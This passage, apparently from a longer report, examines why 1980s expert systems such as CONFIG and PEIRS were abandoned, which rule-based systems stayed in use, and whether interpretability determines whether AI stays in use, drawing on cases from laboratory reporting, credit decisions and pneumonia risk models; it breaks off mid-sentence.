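Sales representatives at a large computer company had much less to gain from an expert system called CONFIG than doctors had from MYCIN, since doctors could learn something from MYCIN's advice. CONFIG's developers intended it to help the representatives put together computer orders without mistakes before quoting a price. Markus and Keil used a system of this kind as their main example in *If We Build It, They Will Come* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1994), an article about technically sound systems that people do not use.

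The company's manufacturing division began CONFIG in the early 1980s, after the success of an earlier project called Verifier. *CompuSys*, a McGraw Hill teaching case, describes what followed. A small group of sales representatives tried a prototype between November 1981 and January 1982. They complained that it was slow, hard to use and separate from the system they used for price quotations. The project's leaders promised to fix these problems and to have CONFIG in sales offices during 1983, but they did not connect it to the quotation system until 1985. Even then, representatives who used CONFIG took longer to prepare a quotation than those who did not.

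Keil (2019), in *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects*, gives two reasons for CONFIG's failure. The developers did not understand how the company sold computers, and the representatives had no incentive to use the system. Over 17 quarters, they used it for no more than 5% of the company's system quotations. Neither Keil nor McGraw Hill gives a figure for the accuracy of CONFIG's configurations.

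The representatives lacked an incentive to use CONFIG, even though configuration errors had caused them significant problems. If CONFIG added 20 minutes to each quotation and one quotation in four led to an order, for example, a representative would spend 80 extra minutes for every accurate order. Much of the benefit, such as fewer missing parts in the factory, went to another department.

The company still assumed large benefits when it forecast CONFIG's net present value, the value today of its future gains minus its costs.

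| Year of forecast | Years it covered | Estimated net present value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | 1982–86 | $43.9 million |
| 1985 | 1985–89 | $55.7 million |
| 1987 | 1987–91 | At least $41.1 million |

These forecasts must have assumed that the representatives would use CONFIG. When they didn't, the next forecast moved the benefits to later years. By 1990 many executives outside manufacturing wanted to abandon the project, and one doubted that anybody would miss it much. But its senior champion, whom the teaching case calls Tom Jones, had kept it out of the formal budget review. In 1992 Jones died and the other leader left the company. A new vice president looked at the project and stopped it.

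The complaints in both accounts concern speed, convenience and the link to price quotations. Neither account reports anyone saying that CONFIG's reasoning was hard to understand.

### Whether CONFIG was Digital's XSEL

CONFIG was very probably XSEL, Digital's system for sales staff, under another name. The evidence is circumstantial, because Keil does not say which company "CompuSys" stands for, but the two systems had almost the same job. Polit explains that XSEL helped a representative fit an order to a customer's needs, then passed the order to XCON with any special requirements. Digital developed XSEL in the early 1980s after XCON's success, much as CONFIG followed Verifier. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review also cites earlier research on an expert system at Digital.

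Mumford and MacDonald's book *XSEL's Progress* (1989) seems more favourable. The bookseller Powell's lists a chapter called "U.S. Acceptance and Success" and a description that stresses how well users took part in the design. This conflicts with Keil's account less than it appears to, because the book came out three years before the company ended CONFIG, and Keil also describes substantial user involvement in that project. Representatives can help design a system, and their managers can accept it, without many representatives using it for daily quotations.

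If the two systems were the same, the representatives had even less reason to use it. XCON, Digital's first expert system, checked VAX orders before the factory built them, so it would catch many of the mistakes made by a representative who had skipped XSEL, the company's second.

### PEIRS: a new hospital computer

PEIRS, the system for commenting on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, made little extra work for its users. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. It could take account of a patient's last five sets of results. The laboratory's earlier automatic comments were very general, such as a standard remark when a result was outside the normal range, and pathologists had to write anything more specific themselves or pick it from a list. With PEIRS, they only had to check the comment and correct it if necessary.

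According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory used PEIRS routinely from 1991 to 1995. It stopped when the hospital introduced a new information system that could not send cases to a program like PEIRS and receive comments back. The account mentions no complaint about the quality of the comments or difficulty understanding the rules, which a pathologist had written.

The account does not include the hospital's reasons for choosing the new system. An information system has to serve wards and offices as well as laboratories, so one laboratory's comments may not have counted for much in the choice. The account comes from advocates of ripple-down rules, who might prefer to blame another computer. But they name a specific obstacle, and the method was later used commercially elsewhere, so a hidden fault in PEIRS's rules is less likely.

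Connecting such a program to a laboratory's records is still a major task for the company that later sold the method. This suggests that some of the computing obstacles MYCIN faced remain. Electronic records removed most of the typing, but an expert system now depends on another supplier's software to send it the data.

### Advice on a small part of the job

A program that helps with a small part of somebody's work can save only a little time. If it halves the time for a task that takes up a tenth of the day, it saves a twentieth of the day, minus the time the user spends opening the program and entering the data.

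This may be why expert systems tended to do better inside larger programs that people already needed. Nurminen and colleagues found evidence for this in seven of their eight long-lived Nokia systems. They also cite a study by Millett and Powell (1996), in which users disliked stand-alone systems because they had to retype data the company already had. Two of the three successful systems that Duchessi and O'Keefe (1995) examined were essentially databases with some expert-system features added.

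MATIAS, which analysed farm loan applications at a Finnish bank, was the exception among the Nokia systems. It could be useful by itself because its rules covered most of a complicated decision for branch staff who were not loan experts.

Nokia's experience also suggests that different users wanted to understand different things. Staff who were not experts tended to rely almost blindly on a system's results. Engineers and planners wanted to understand a proposed solution and adjust it before they accepted it. For example, Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but its users mostly moved the tasks around by hand on a chart. They could judge the schedule by looking at it, without knowing how the program had produced it, so a clear display was more useful to them than a list of rules.

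### People who pay the cost for somebody else's benefit

Like CONFIG, Profiling, an expert system for selling insurance, depended on independent sales staff. *Knowledge Workers and Radically New Technology*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, examines how four insurance companies tried to get more than 5,000 salespeople to use it. Managers wanted to change how these people worked, but they could not press too hard without driving away the best performers.

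The researcher interviewed more than 100 salespeople and managers before and after each company introduced the system, and measured use from the system's transaction records instead of asking people about it. The researcher concluded that managers needed to combine several measures, consider the politics of the whole organisation and keep up the project's momentum. One of the companies, Sun Alliance, also had a legal reason to collect customer information, because a British law required insurance agents to show that they knew the customer and had given the best advice. An outside requirement like this can make a system useful to the person entering the data, even when the company gets most of the commercial benefit.

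### Dependence on one person

Many expert systems were small enough for one person to build, which kept costs down but left nobody to take over from them. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found in *Expert systems in UK business* that a typical project took three months to two years of one person's work, not counting maintenance. Some projects also depended too heavily on a single departmental manager, and could lose both their protector and their budget if that manager changed jobs.

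In all but one of the industrial applications of ripple-down rules that the method's advocates knew of, someone with direct experience of the method had promoted it. The method's spread therefore depended partly on where those people happened to work next.

When an owner gives "loss of the sponsor" as the reason for dropping a system, the system may have been a good one, or the sponsor may have been keeping an unwanted one alive. Jones and Smith kept CONFIG going for years after it should have been clear that the sales force did not want it, and their departure gave the company a chance to look at the evidence.

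### Handing a system to ordinary computing staff

A specialist AI group often built an expert system and then expected another department to run it. After XCON, Digital set up a group of four AI professionals to build expert systems for other parts of the company. The group defined the task, designed the system and collected the knowledge, but was not responsible for long-term maintenance. It had funding for two years and was then supposed to support itself with payments from other departments. Polit reports that the group built two successful systems, but that the arrangement favoured projects with quick results over work that could have supported a wider range of systems.

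Staff who inherited an expert system often could not use their normal tools. Nurminen and colleagues found that most environments for building these systems did not work easily with standard debuggers or with software for tracking versions of a program. Nokia therefore rewrote several successful systems in common programming languages. This took extra work but gave the developers a chance to make the programs faster and more reliable.

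Some computing departments in the British survey regarded all programming as one discipline, distrusted programs that users had written themselves, and thought the department should lead any large project. A department with these views had little reason to adopt an unfamiliar program built by someone else.

Even a well-run system could be hard to justify in a company whose main business was something else. Its benefits were indirect and hard to measure, while its maintenance costs were obvious. At Nokia, three of the eight systems moved to independent companies, which could sell the software to other customers and spread the cost across them.

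### What other studies found

Most projects never got far enough to be included in a study of success. A review of *XSEL's Progress* cites a 1988 report by the consultants Ovum, who interviewed 16 British companies and found that 12 had no expert system in operation.

Nurminen and colleagues summarise three studies of success and failure, including the two already mentioned. The third, by Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson (1996), is much larger.

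| Study | Sample | Factors linked to success or failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson | 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont, mostly very small and built by one person | Importance of the problem, the developers and the shell; less certainly, the users, their involvement and the effect on their jobs |
| Duchessi and O'Keefe | Three successes and three failures at three companies | Management support, an urgent problem, clear business benefits and users' personal stake in the system |
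| Millett and Powell | One anonymous company | Success: a champion and an important early system. Failure: poor project control and too little money for maintenance |

Management support mattered in Duchessi and O'Keefe's six cases but not in the DuPont study. The size of the systems may explain the difference. A small program that an employee writes for a local problem needs much less help from senior managers than a project that crosses several departments. Support may also have varied too little within DuPont to show an effect.

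None of these summaries lists opacity as a cause of failure, but this is limited evidence that opacity played no part, because a statistical study can identify only factors its designers chose to measure. At DuPont, shell quality was one of the factors linked to success, and it may have included how well the shell explained its conclusions.

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins visited 14 of the 15 British organisations they approached. They chose organisations likely to have useful experience, so their sample was not representative. They reported that companies that started with a large project seemed more likely to fail, mainly because of "subjective human reactions" and not necessarily because of a fault in the program. They described this finding as unconfirmed.

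### Whether organisational causes hide technical ones

The term "subjective human reactions" is broad enough to include a sensible reaction to a bad program. If people stop using a system because it is too slow, a survey may record this as a lack of user acceptance. Terms like "organisational factors" can therefore make the technology look better than it was.

The three main cases all had technical and organisational problems.

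| System | Technical problem | Organisational problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | Slow shared computer, typed answers, no link to laboratory records | Doctors saw no need for it; specialists were leaving; funding was scarce |
| CONFIG | Slow; no link to price quotations until 1985 | Representatives gained little; its leaders avoided a formal review |
| PEIRS | New hospital system could not exchange cases with it | The hospital chose a system without that ability |

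Markus and Keil partly accept the objection. They argue that people blame unfriendly software or poor management when a system goes unused, though the cause is often a design that does not suit the way the business works. In extreme cases, they think, managers cannot get people to use the system however hard they try. On this view, CONFIG failed because of a design mistake about selling computers, not about configuring them.

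In 1985, CONFIG's developers linked it to the price quotation system, which dealt with one of the main technical complaints, but five years later it had still not caught on. The missing link was therefore not the whole problem, though this is only a rough test because CONFIG was still slow to use.

The objection is much stronger for maintenance. Nurminen and colleagues found that even changing one number in one rule required a thorough understanding of the possible effects. The developers of RFT, Nokia's system for designing radio circuits, found it fairly easy to prototype the design rules but had trouble keeping them up to date.

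The shortage of maintenance money that Millett and Powell found could therefore partly reflect rules that nobody could safely change, as could the failed handovers in Gill's survey. This is less likely for the small systems common in Britain, because D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought they were far easier to keep up to date than large programs in COBOL, the usual business language of the time.

Owners did not always abandon systems that were difficult to maintain. MATIAS had a few thousand if-then rules, and its developers had the usual trouble checking and maintaining them. The bank put it into production anyway, and it was apparently still in use when Nurminen and colleagues wrote about it more than a decade later.

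## Where readable rules stayed in use

About a third of the commercial systems in Gill's survey were still thriving in 1992. Rule processing later spread further, mostly inside programs that nobody called expert systems. Senator describes how it became a feature of Oracle and other database software because large companies ran on their databases. For example, several clerks might change the same airline reservation over a few days, and a separate expert system that could not reach the shared record was little use to them.

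Rules that survived in this way are hard to count, since sellers often had no reason to mention them. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that Erudine, which rebuilt old business software and apparently had over 70 staff at one stage, never acknowledged that its product used ripple-down rules.

### Company policies, tax and hospital alerts

A business rules engine is an inference engine for a company's policies. An insurer's website might send each application to the engine, which applies a rule such as "if the driver is under 21 and the car is worth more than £30,000, refer the application to an underwriter." If the insurer raises the age to 23, somebody edits that rule without changing the website.

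Many engines also let an author write related rules as a table, with a row for each combination of age and value. Software can then check whether two rows cover the same driver, or whether some driver falls under no row. This removes much of the need for conflict resolution. The check finds gaps only among the conditions included in the table.

Policies are much easier to turn into rules than a specialist's judgement, because an insurer decides what its own policy is and nobody has to extract it from an expert who can't fully explain it. The work is still slow, though. *Business as Rulesual* (2025) reports that people still translate policies into rule engines by hand, and that this process is prone to error and hard to keep up when policies change often.

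Tax-preparation programs have the same advantage, because a legislature has already written down who may claim what. They also skip questions much as MYCIN did, so a user who reports no children never sees the questions about childcare.

Hospital ordering systems warn a doctor who prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The warning needs little more than one MYCIN-style rule, but the program takes the facts from the patient's record, so the doctor doesn't have to ask for advice or type anything extra. Medscope, an Australian service that advises pharmacists about drug interactions, uses ripple-down rules. Over 1,200 pharmacists have used it since 2009, and it has made 800,000 recommendations. They use it voluntarily, so they presumably find some of the advice useful.

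Banks also use rules to screen card payments, usually alongside a statistical score. For example, a rule might flag a purchase to be held if it was made abroad a few minutes after one at home. American Express used a related system, Authorizer's Assistant, in the 1980s.

### Configurators that no longer depend on rule order

Product configuration software is now an ordinary part of corporate systems from SAP, Oracle and others, but most of it has moved away from rules like R1's. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, gives two reasons: rules mixed facts about the product with instructions for solving the problem, and the result could depend on the order of the rules.

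One example uses two whole numbers from 1 to 10, where x must be greater than y. A rule might be "if x is 10, then y is 9". This gives one acceptable answer, but it rules out other values of y that the requirement allows, and it can't be used to find x from y. The constraint "x > y" allows all 45 acceptable pairs and works in either direction. A separate general program finds values that satisfy all the constraints together, so a maintainer can add a constraint without working out when the program will apply it. AT&T's PROSE was an early step toward this approach.

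Constraints are at least as readable as rules, but customers expect a configurator on a website to respond within about a second. For large products, developers may therefore compile the constraints in advance into structures such as binary decision diagrams, which are large networks of yes-or-no branches. People still maintain the original constraints, but the configurator runs the compiled version, which is impractical to read.

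### Laboratory reports written by ripple-down rules

The clearest survivor in something like its original form is software for commenting on laboratory results. Members of the group behind PEIRS, the Sydney hospital's system, founded Pacific Knowledge Systems (PKS) to sell the method. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives figures that are now several years old:

- Over 90 sites used the software, with more than 800 knowledge bases that the users had built themselves.
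- These produced over 28 million patient reports a year, and laboratories issued more than 80% of them without a person checking.
- The largest knowledge base had about 16,000 rules.

Paul Compton, who reports these figures, helped to invent the method and discloses a small shareholding in PKS. Many of the figures come from the company's documents.

One knowledge base in the account reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, so the total was at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule. The company reports a similar median of a minute or two. As with PEIRS, the hours cover only entering the rules.

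Beamtree, an Australian company, now sells the software as RippleDown. In its *FY26 Annual Results* (2026), Beamtree reported that RippleDown handles over 100 million cases a year in about 25 countries and that 90% of reporting in client laboratories is automated. The earlier figure of 28 million reports may not be comparable, but use has clearly not collapsed. The business is still small. The diagnostics division's recurring revenue that year was A$7.9 million, or at most about eight Australian cents a case, up 6% from the year before. Beamtree claims in its *Interim Report* (2026) that it keeps nearly all its customers in its core markets.

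RippleDown is an empty shell, a kind of product that sold badly in the 1980s. According to PKS's *About RippleDown*, it comes without rules, and the customer's own specialists add them after some training. Laboratories have much less to do before the software is useful than buyers of the earlier shells did, because their results are already in electronic form and a pathologist who checks reports notices mistakes in the course of normal work.

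The company also addressed the problem that ended PEIRS. RippleDown can exchange data with many laboratory information systems through common medical standards and custom links. Before each upgrade, PKS runs tests on copies of every customer's databases to check that existing rules still work. A single hospital department could hardly have afforded this work for its own program.

A vendor can still drop a product for commercial reasons while hospitals are using it. Beamtree's *BMT FY26 Full-Year Investor Update* (2026) announced that the company would keep investing in RippleDown but wind down its Ainsoff Deterioration Index, a patient-monitoring tool. The company said it wanted to concentrate on the products with the strongest demand and margins.

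### Finding names and facts in text

Researchers had largely given up on rules for extracting information from text by the time companies were widely selling products that used them. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) compared the two groups on entity extraction, which is finding names of people, companies and the like in documents. They classified 41 commercial products and 177 papers from three leading conferences.

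| | Rules only | Both | Machine learning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers, 2003–2012 | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| All vendors, 2013 | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Large vendors, 2013 | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Some researchers used rules without advertising it. Chiticariu and colleagues had trouble identifying systems that combined rules with machine learning, because researchers called the rules "entity type constraints" or "seed dictionaries" in their papers and emphasized the machine learning.

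They argued that businesses valued rules for their interpretability, which made a program easier to adopt, debug and maintain. Much of this is what this report calls readability. If a customer wanted people's full names without "Mr" or "Dr", a developer could remove a few rules, whereas the machine-learning systems of the time had to be retrained, which could mean labelling many new examples. Businesses also often changed what they wanted to extract, and even a basic term such as "revenue" could mean something different at each company.

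This is some of the best evidence that readability helped to keep a technology in use, but it comes from three people with a stake in the answer. All of them worked at IBM, which had three products in the sample and which they list among the vendors that relied entirely on rules. They classified products from analysts' reports and sales literature, so the table shows what companies offered, not how much customers used it. In their experience, rules were also faster and took less memory, and rules needed no labelled data. Customers could have preferred rules for those reasons alone.

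Language models have since weakened the case for writing rules by hand. A user who doesn't want "Mr" can now say so in the instructions. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* compared the two approaches for extracting how a disease behaved from clinical notes. Writing the rules took about two months of full-time work, while writing the instructions for GPT-4 took about a day and gave similar results.

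Rules still do well on some narrow tasks. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* compared them with CamemBERT, a trained language model, on French-language hospital records. CamemBERT did best on conditions with plenty of labelled examples, such as smoking. For family history of cancer, where examples were scarce, the rules scored 0.94 out of 1 and CamemBERT scored 0.73.

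It is less clear how well rules transfer to new settings. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* found that rules beat language models on two tasks, but warned that rules written for one set of notes might work less well on another. But at IBM, ripple-down rules and two machine-learning methods did about equally well on Indian street addresses from the area that supplied the training data, and the rules did much better on addresses from all over India. Compton attributes this to the rule writers' understanding of what an address should look like. Those machine-learning methods were much weaker than current language models, which were trained on addresses from everywhere.

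### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a legal reason to know how a credit decision was made. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Stating that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", in the wording BankersOnline reproduces, isn't enough.

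The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* explains that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

A scorecard makes this easy because it gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100.

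| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Debts compared with income | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Total | 70 | 102 | 32 |

The lender lists length of residence as the first reason and debts as the second. A clerk could do the calculation by hand, and the shortfalls add up exactly to the difference in the totals. Fixed rules are even easier to explain. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must give bankruptcy as the reason.

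An opaque model, such as one that combines hundreds of decision trees, doesn't assign separate points to each factor, but the lender can estimate them by changing the applicant's details and seeing how the score changes. Suppose a model adds 20 points for a long time at the same address, in the same job, or both, and the applicant has neither. Changing either one adds 20 points, but changing both also adds only 20. Shapley values, a widely used method, average each factor's effect over every order of making the changes, which gives 10 points to each factor here. The lender can then rank the factors and print the top few on the notice.

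The commentary allows such methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes. It is harder to tell whether a particular estimate meets that standard, because two reasonable methods may rank the same applicant's factors differently, and they can't be checked against the simple subtraction that a scorecard allows.

In 2022 the CFPB issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, about applying these requirements to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons whatever kind of model they use.

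The law requires much less than interpretability. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that the period was too short, let alone why that matters. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. MYCIN's WHY command gave a doctor a fuller explanation. The requirement favours scorecards because they produce accurate reasons with little effort, but it does not rule out opaque models, and lenders might well have kept scorecards anyway because they cost little to run and are easy to check.

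### Fixed rules beside language models

Some developers now use rules for the routine part of a job and a language model for the rest. In *Who labels best?* (2026), Fink, Bischoff and colleagues tested this on 2,923 reports of chest scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at 14 German hospitals had written the reports using a template. A program with exact-match rules extracted 14 items from each report and flagged any entry that did not match a permitted answer. Only the flagged entries went to a language model.

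The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of all the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 0.81 |
| Eight radiologists, pooled | 0.92 |
| Best language models alone | 0.98 |
| Rules, then a language model for failures | 0.99 |

Only 420 reports had a flagged entry, so the combined method needed 85.6% fewer calls to the model. Its small lead in accuracy is less certain, because Fink and colleagues assumed that the entries the rules accepted were correct and had radiologists review only the rejected ones. This favored the combined method, but probably only slightly, since they found no mistakes when they audited 400 accepted entries.

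These rules failed much more usefully than MYCIN did on McCarthy's cholera patient. A template has a fixed list of permitted answers, so the program could detect an entry outside the list and pass it on. Few of the tasks companies gave expert systems in the 1980s had such clear limits.

It also matters whether the rules or the model makes the final decision. *Plant Memory* (2026) compared rules with a language model on 399 synthetic maintenance orders from a factory. In 88.9% of cases, the rules correctly identified how a machine had failed, compared with 55.4% for the model. The model often treated a worn part as planned work because the order was labeled "preventive". When its answers could override the rules, the accuracy of the final diagnosis fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The developers then let the model fill in only what the rules had left blank, which slightly improved some fields and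 harmed none. They used one mid-sized model at a low reasoning setting, and a stronger model might reverse the ranking. They had also not yet tested the rules on the messier text of a real plant.

Another approach uses the language model only to write the rules. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gave a model labelled examples from European human-rights judgments, and the model wrote text patterns to find personal information in them. The model then proposed repairs where the patterns failed, and RuleChef kept a repair only if it passed a test on examples set aside for testing. Learning took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the model, and after that only the rules ran.

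RuleChef's conflict resolution is also very different from R1's. When two rules with the same priority disagree, the program uses the one that was right more often on the test examples, with a discount for small samples, so a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 doesn't override one that was right 95 times out of 100. Adding a condition to a rule doesn't automatically give it precedence.

The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per passage, while asking the language model directly took about 1,500. They were more accurate than the model on items with a regular form, such as dates and case numbers, but less accurate on names, places and occupations. On full judgments, 22 rules found about 72% of the personal information, while an older neural network trained for the task had found about 92%. The rules missed too much to be used for anonymising documents without a human check.

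Kovács and colleagues list the attractions of rules as low running costs, identical results every time, and decisions that people can inspect and edit. They also argue that in regulated fields such as medicine and finance, nobody can certify a prediction that doesn't trace back to an explicit pattern. American credit rules show that this claim is too strong, since a lender may use an opaque model if it can give accurate reasons for its decisions. Not everyone can inspect the rules, either. One of RuleChef's better rules matches "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, but it is written in a notation that only a programmer can read.

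Companies can also use the model to turn their own guidelines into rules for staff to approve. In *SAGE* (2026), a model extracts candidate rules from a document and links each to the passage it came from. The system rewrites them in a fixed format with 26 fields, then compares them with existing rules to find duplicates and contradictions. Doubtful rules go to a quality manager or a project manager. Readability is useful here because the manager has to compare each rule with the guideline before approving it.

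### How the survivors differed from the abandoned systems

The table compares three kinds of rule-based or scorecard system that lasted with three systems that did not.

| System | Stable subject | Narrow task | Users maintain it | Linked to existing software | Legal duty to give reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RippleDown (in use) | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commercial text extraction (in use) | No, customers' needs change | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | In some uses |
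| Credit scorecards (in use) | Fairly | Yes | Lender's staff | Yes | Yes |
| PEIRS (ended 1995) | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Until the hospital changed systems | No |
| CONFIG (ended 1992) | No, new computers | Yes | No | Only from 1985, in part | No |
| MYCIN (never adopted) | No, new drugs | Yes | No | No | No |

All six had a narrow task, so that does not separate the two groups. A narrow task may have been necessary, but it was clearly not enough. Rules could also stay in use without a stable subject. Text extraction lasted even though customers kept changing their requirements, perhaps because a small edit was often enough. Digital, which could pay for a large maintenance staff, kept XCON for years despite constant changes to its products.

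Connection to existing software is the factor that best matches which systems stayed in use. The most informative comparison is between PEIRS and RippleDown, because they used the same method for the same kind of task and pathologists maintained both. PEIRS ended when it lost its connection to the hospital's records. RippleDown's owner treats such connections as part of the product. But companies put more effort into connecting software they already value, so some of these connections may be a result of a system's success rather than a cause of it.

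Letting users maintain the rules did not keep PEIRS in use, but it probably explains how RippleDown could spread to laboratories that would never have hired a knowledge engineer. Credit is the only case where the legal duty clearly applies, so that duty can't explain the other cases. Six cases, chosen because someone wrote about them, are too few to support a more exact conclusion.

Readability plausibly helped wherever the person who had to change a rule could read it, as with the developer who edits a rule to stop it extracting "Mr" or the manager who approves a rule from *SAGE*. It also helped RippleDown's pathologists, but less so, because they mostly looked at a case and chose the feature that mattered, and no one could keep 16,000 rules in mind. The doctor who received the report saw the comment but not the rule behind it.

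Elsewhere, readability made little difference. Most people who use tax software never look at its rules and would be just as happy if it calculated the same tax another way. Ivis, a company that supplied Tesco's online shop, used ripple-down rules to suggest products, such as a Pacific island holiday to a British customer looking at Spain. Its clients had apparently written hundreds of thousands of these rules by 2006, but shoppers saw only the suggestions.

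## Does interpretability decide whether AI stays in use?

Many AI researchers think people will not trust a system with important work unless somebody can explain how it works, and the head of at least one leading AI company has argued something similar.

### Who makes the claim

In 2016 DARPA, the agency behind the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, began a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). By then the AI boom relied on deep neural networks, which store what they learn from examples as huge sets of numbers instead of rules. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage".

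The word "appropriately" matters because a good explanation of a bad system should make people trust it less. Some participants in the programme put more weight on getting people to use AI. Their paper, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), describes the core goal as letting people use the newest models without sacrificing performance, and reports that it was hard to get people to accept and trust AI.

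*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) argues that people can trust software because they have inspected the code, understood its logic or tested it. Many AI systems are nearly impossible to inspect or understand, and thorough testing may be impossible or too dangerous, as with self-driving cars. The survey therefore concludes that people are unlikely to trust AI with important tasks unless it can be explained. But this leaves out the most common reason people trust software, which is that it has worked well so far for them and for others.

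*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that many researchers still think understanding how a system works internally is key to trusting it. The paper objects that a system that was always right would need no explanations. That is true, but real systems make mistakes, so users still need some way to decide when to rely on them.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, wrote that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since he also wrote that the company hopes to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. Amodei added that the law blocks opaque models from some uses, such as mortgage decisions. This is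 too broad, because American lenders may use an opaque model if they can give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

### Three versions of the claim

These statements differ in strength. Interpretability could be enough to keep a system in use, necessary for it, or only helpful. The 2023 survey comes close to calling it necessary for important tasks, and Amodei makes a similar claim about particular settings. Few people would say outright that interpretability is enough, but critics are attacking that claim when they point out that expert systems were readable and failed anyway.

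| Version | Evidence that would count against it | What expert systems contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability is enough | An interpretable system that people dropped | Many readable systems that people dropped |
| Interpretability is necessary | An opaque system that people kept | XCON, if it counts as opaque |
| Interpretability improves the odds | Opaque systems lasting as long as similar interpretable ones | Almost nothing, for lack of a comparison group |

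The record clearly shows that readable rules and trace explanations are not enough to keep a system in use. It is weaker evidence about whether full interpretability would be enough, since few of the larger systems had it. But even a system that everyone understood perfectly could lose its purpose, as PlanPower did at Travelers Insurance, or its connection to other software, as PEIRS did.

The same failures are not evidence against the claim that AI must be interpretable to stay in use, because a readable system can fail for other reasons. Evidence against it would be an opaque system that stayed in use. XCON is probably one, since Digital used it for years although no one person could predict what the whole program would do.

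Testing whether interpretability helps a system stay in use would require survival rates for both readable and opaque systems. About a third of the expert systems in Gill's survey were still thriving in 1992. Readability might have improved their chances if only a tenth of comparable opaque systems had lasted that long, or reduced them if half had. Nobody can make this comparison, because companies in the 1980s had few opaque systems that did the same jobs.

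### The pneumonia network that researchers set aside

The best-known case of people rejecting an accurate system because it was opaque comes from American pneumonia research in the 1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included a program that learned if-then rules, a neural network, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the weights.

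Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one set of pneumonia records, the rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have denied asthmatic patients the care that was keeping them alive.

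The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma information, but they worried because they could not tell what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive treatment, and the network might then rate pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. The regression model contained the same error about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

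Opacity was the direct reason for this decision, so the case is much better evidence than a survey of what people say they want. But it does not show that opacity makes people stop using a working system, because the network had never been in use. The decision also came from researchers who were planning a clinical trial, had a duty to protect patients, and knew about a specific danger.

It is also unclear how much accuracy they gave up. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a large difference. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

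Cooper and colleagues used a more practical measure on those 14,199 patients. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the test patients, fewer than 20 of the roughly 1,300 people chosen with each model had died. They estimated that it would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and the other models. On these data, the researchers could therefore choose the interpretable model with little loss in performance. A hospital might decide differently if the opaque model would clearly save more lives.

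As with MYCIN, people could read and check the rules they had but could not see what was missing. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the data contained similar misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule-learning program had produced no rules about these patterns, so nobody noticed them until researchers built a newer kind of model.

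The newer model, which Caruana and colleagues call a GA2M, adds up a separate risk score for each fact about the patient and for some pairs of facts:

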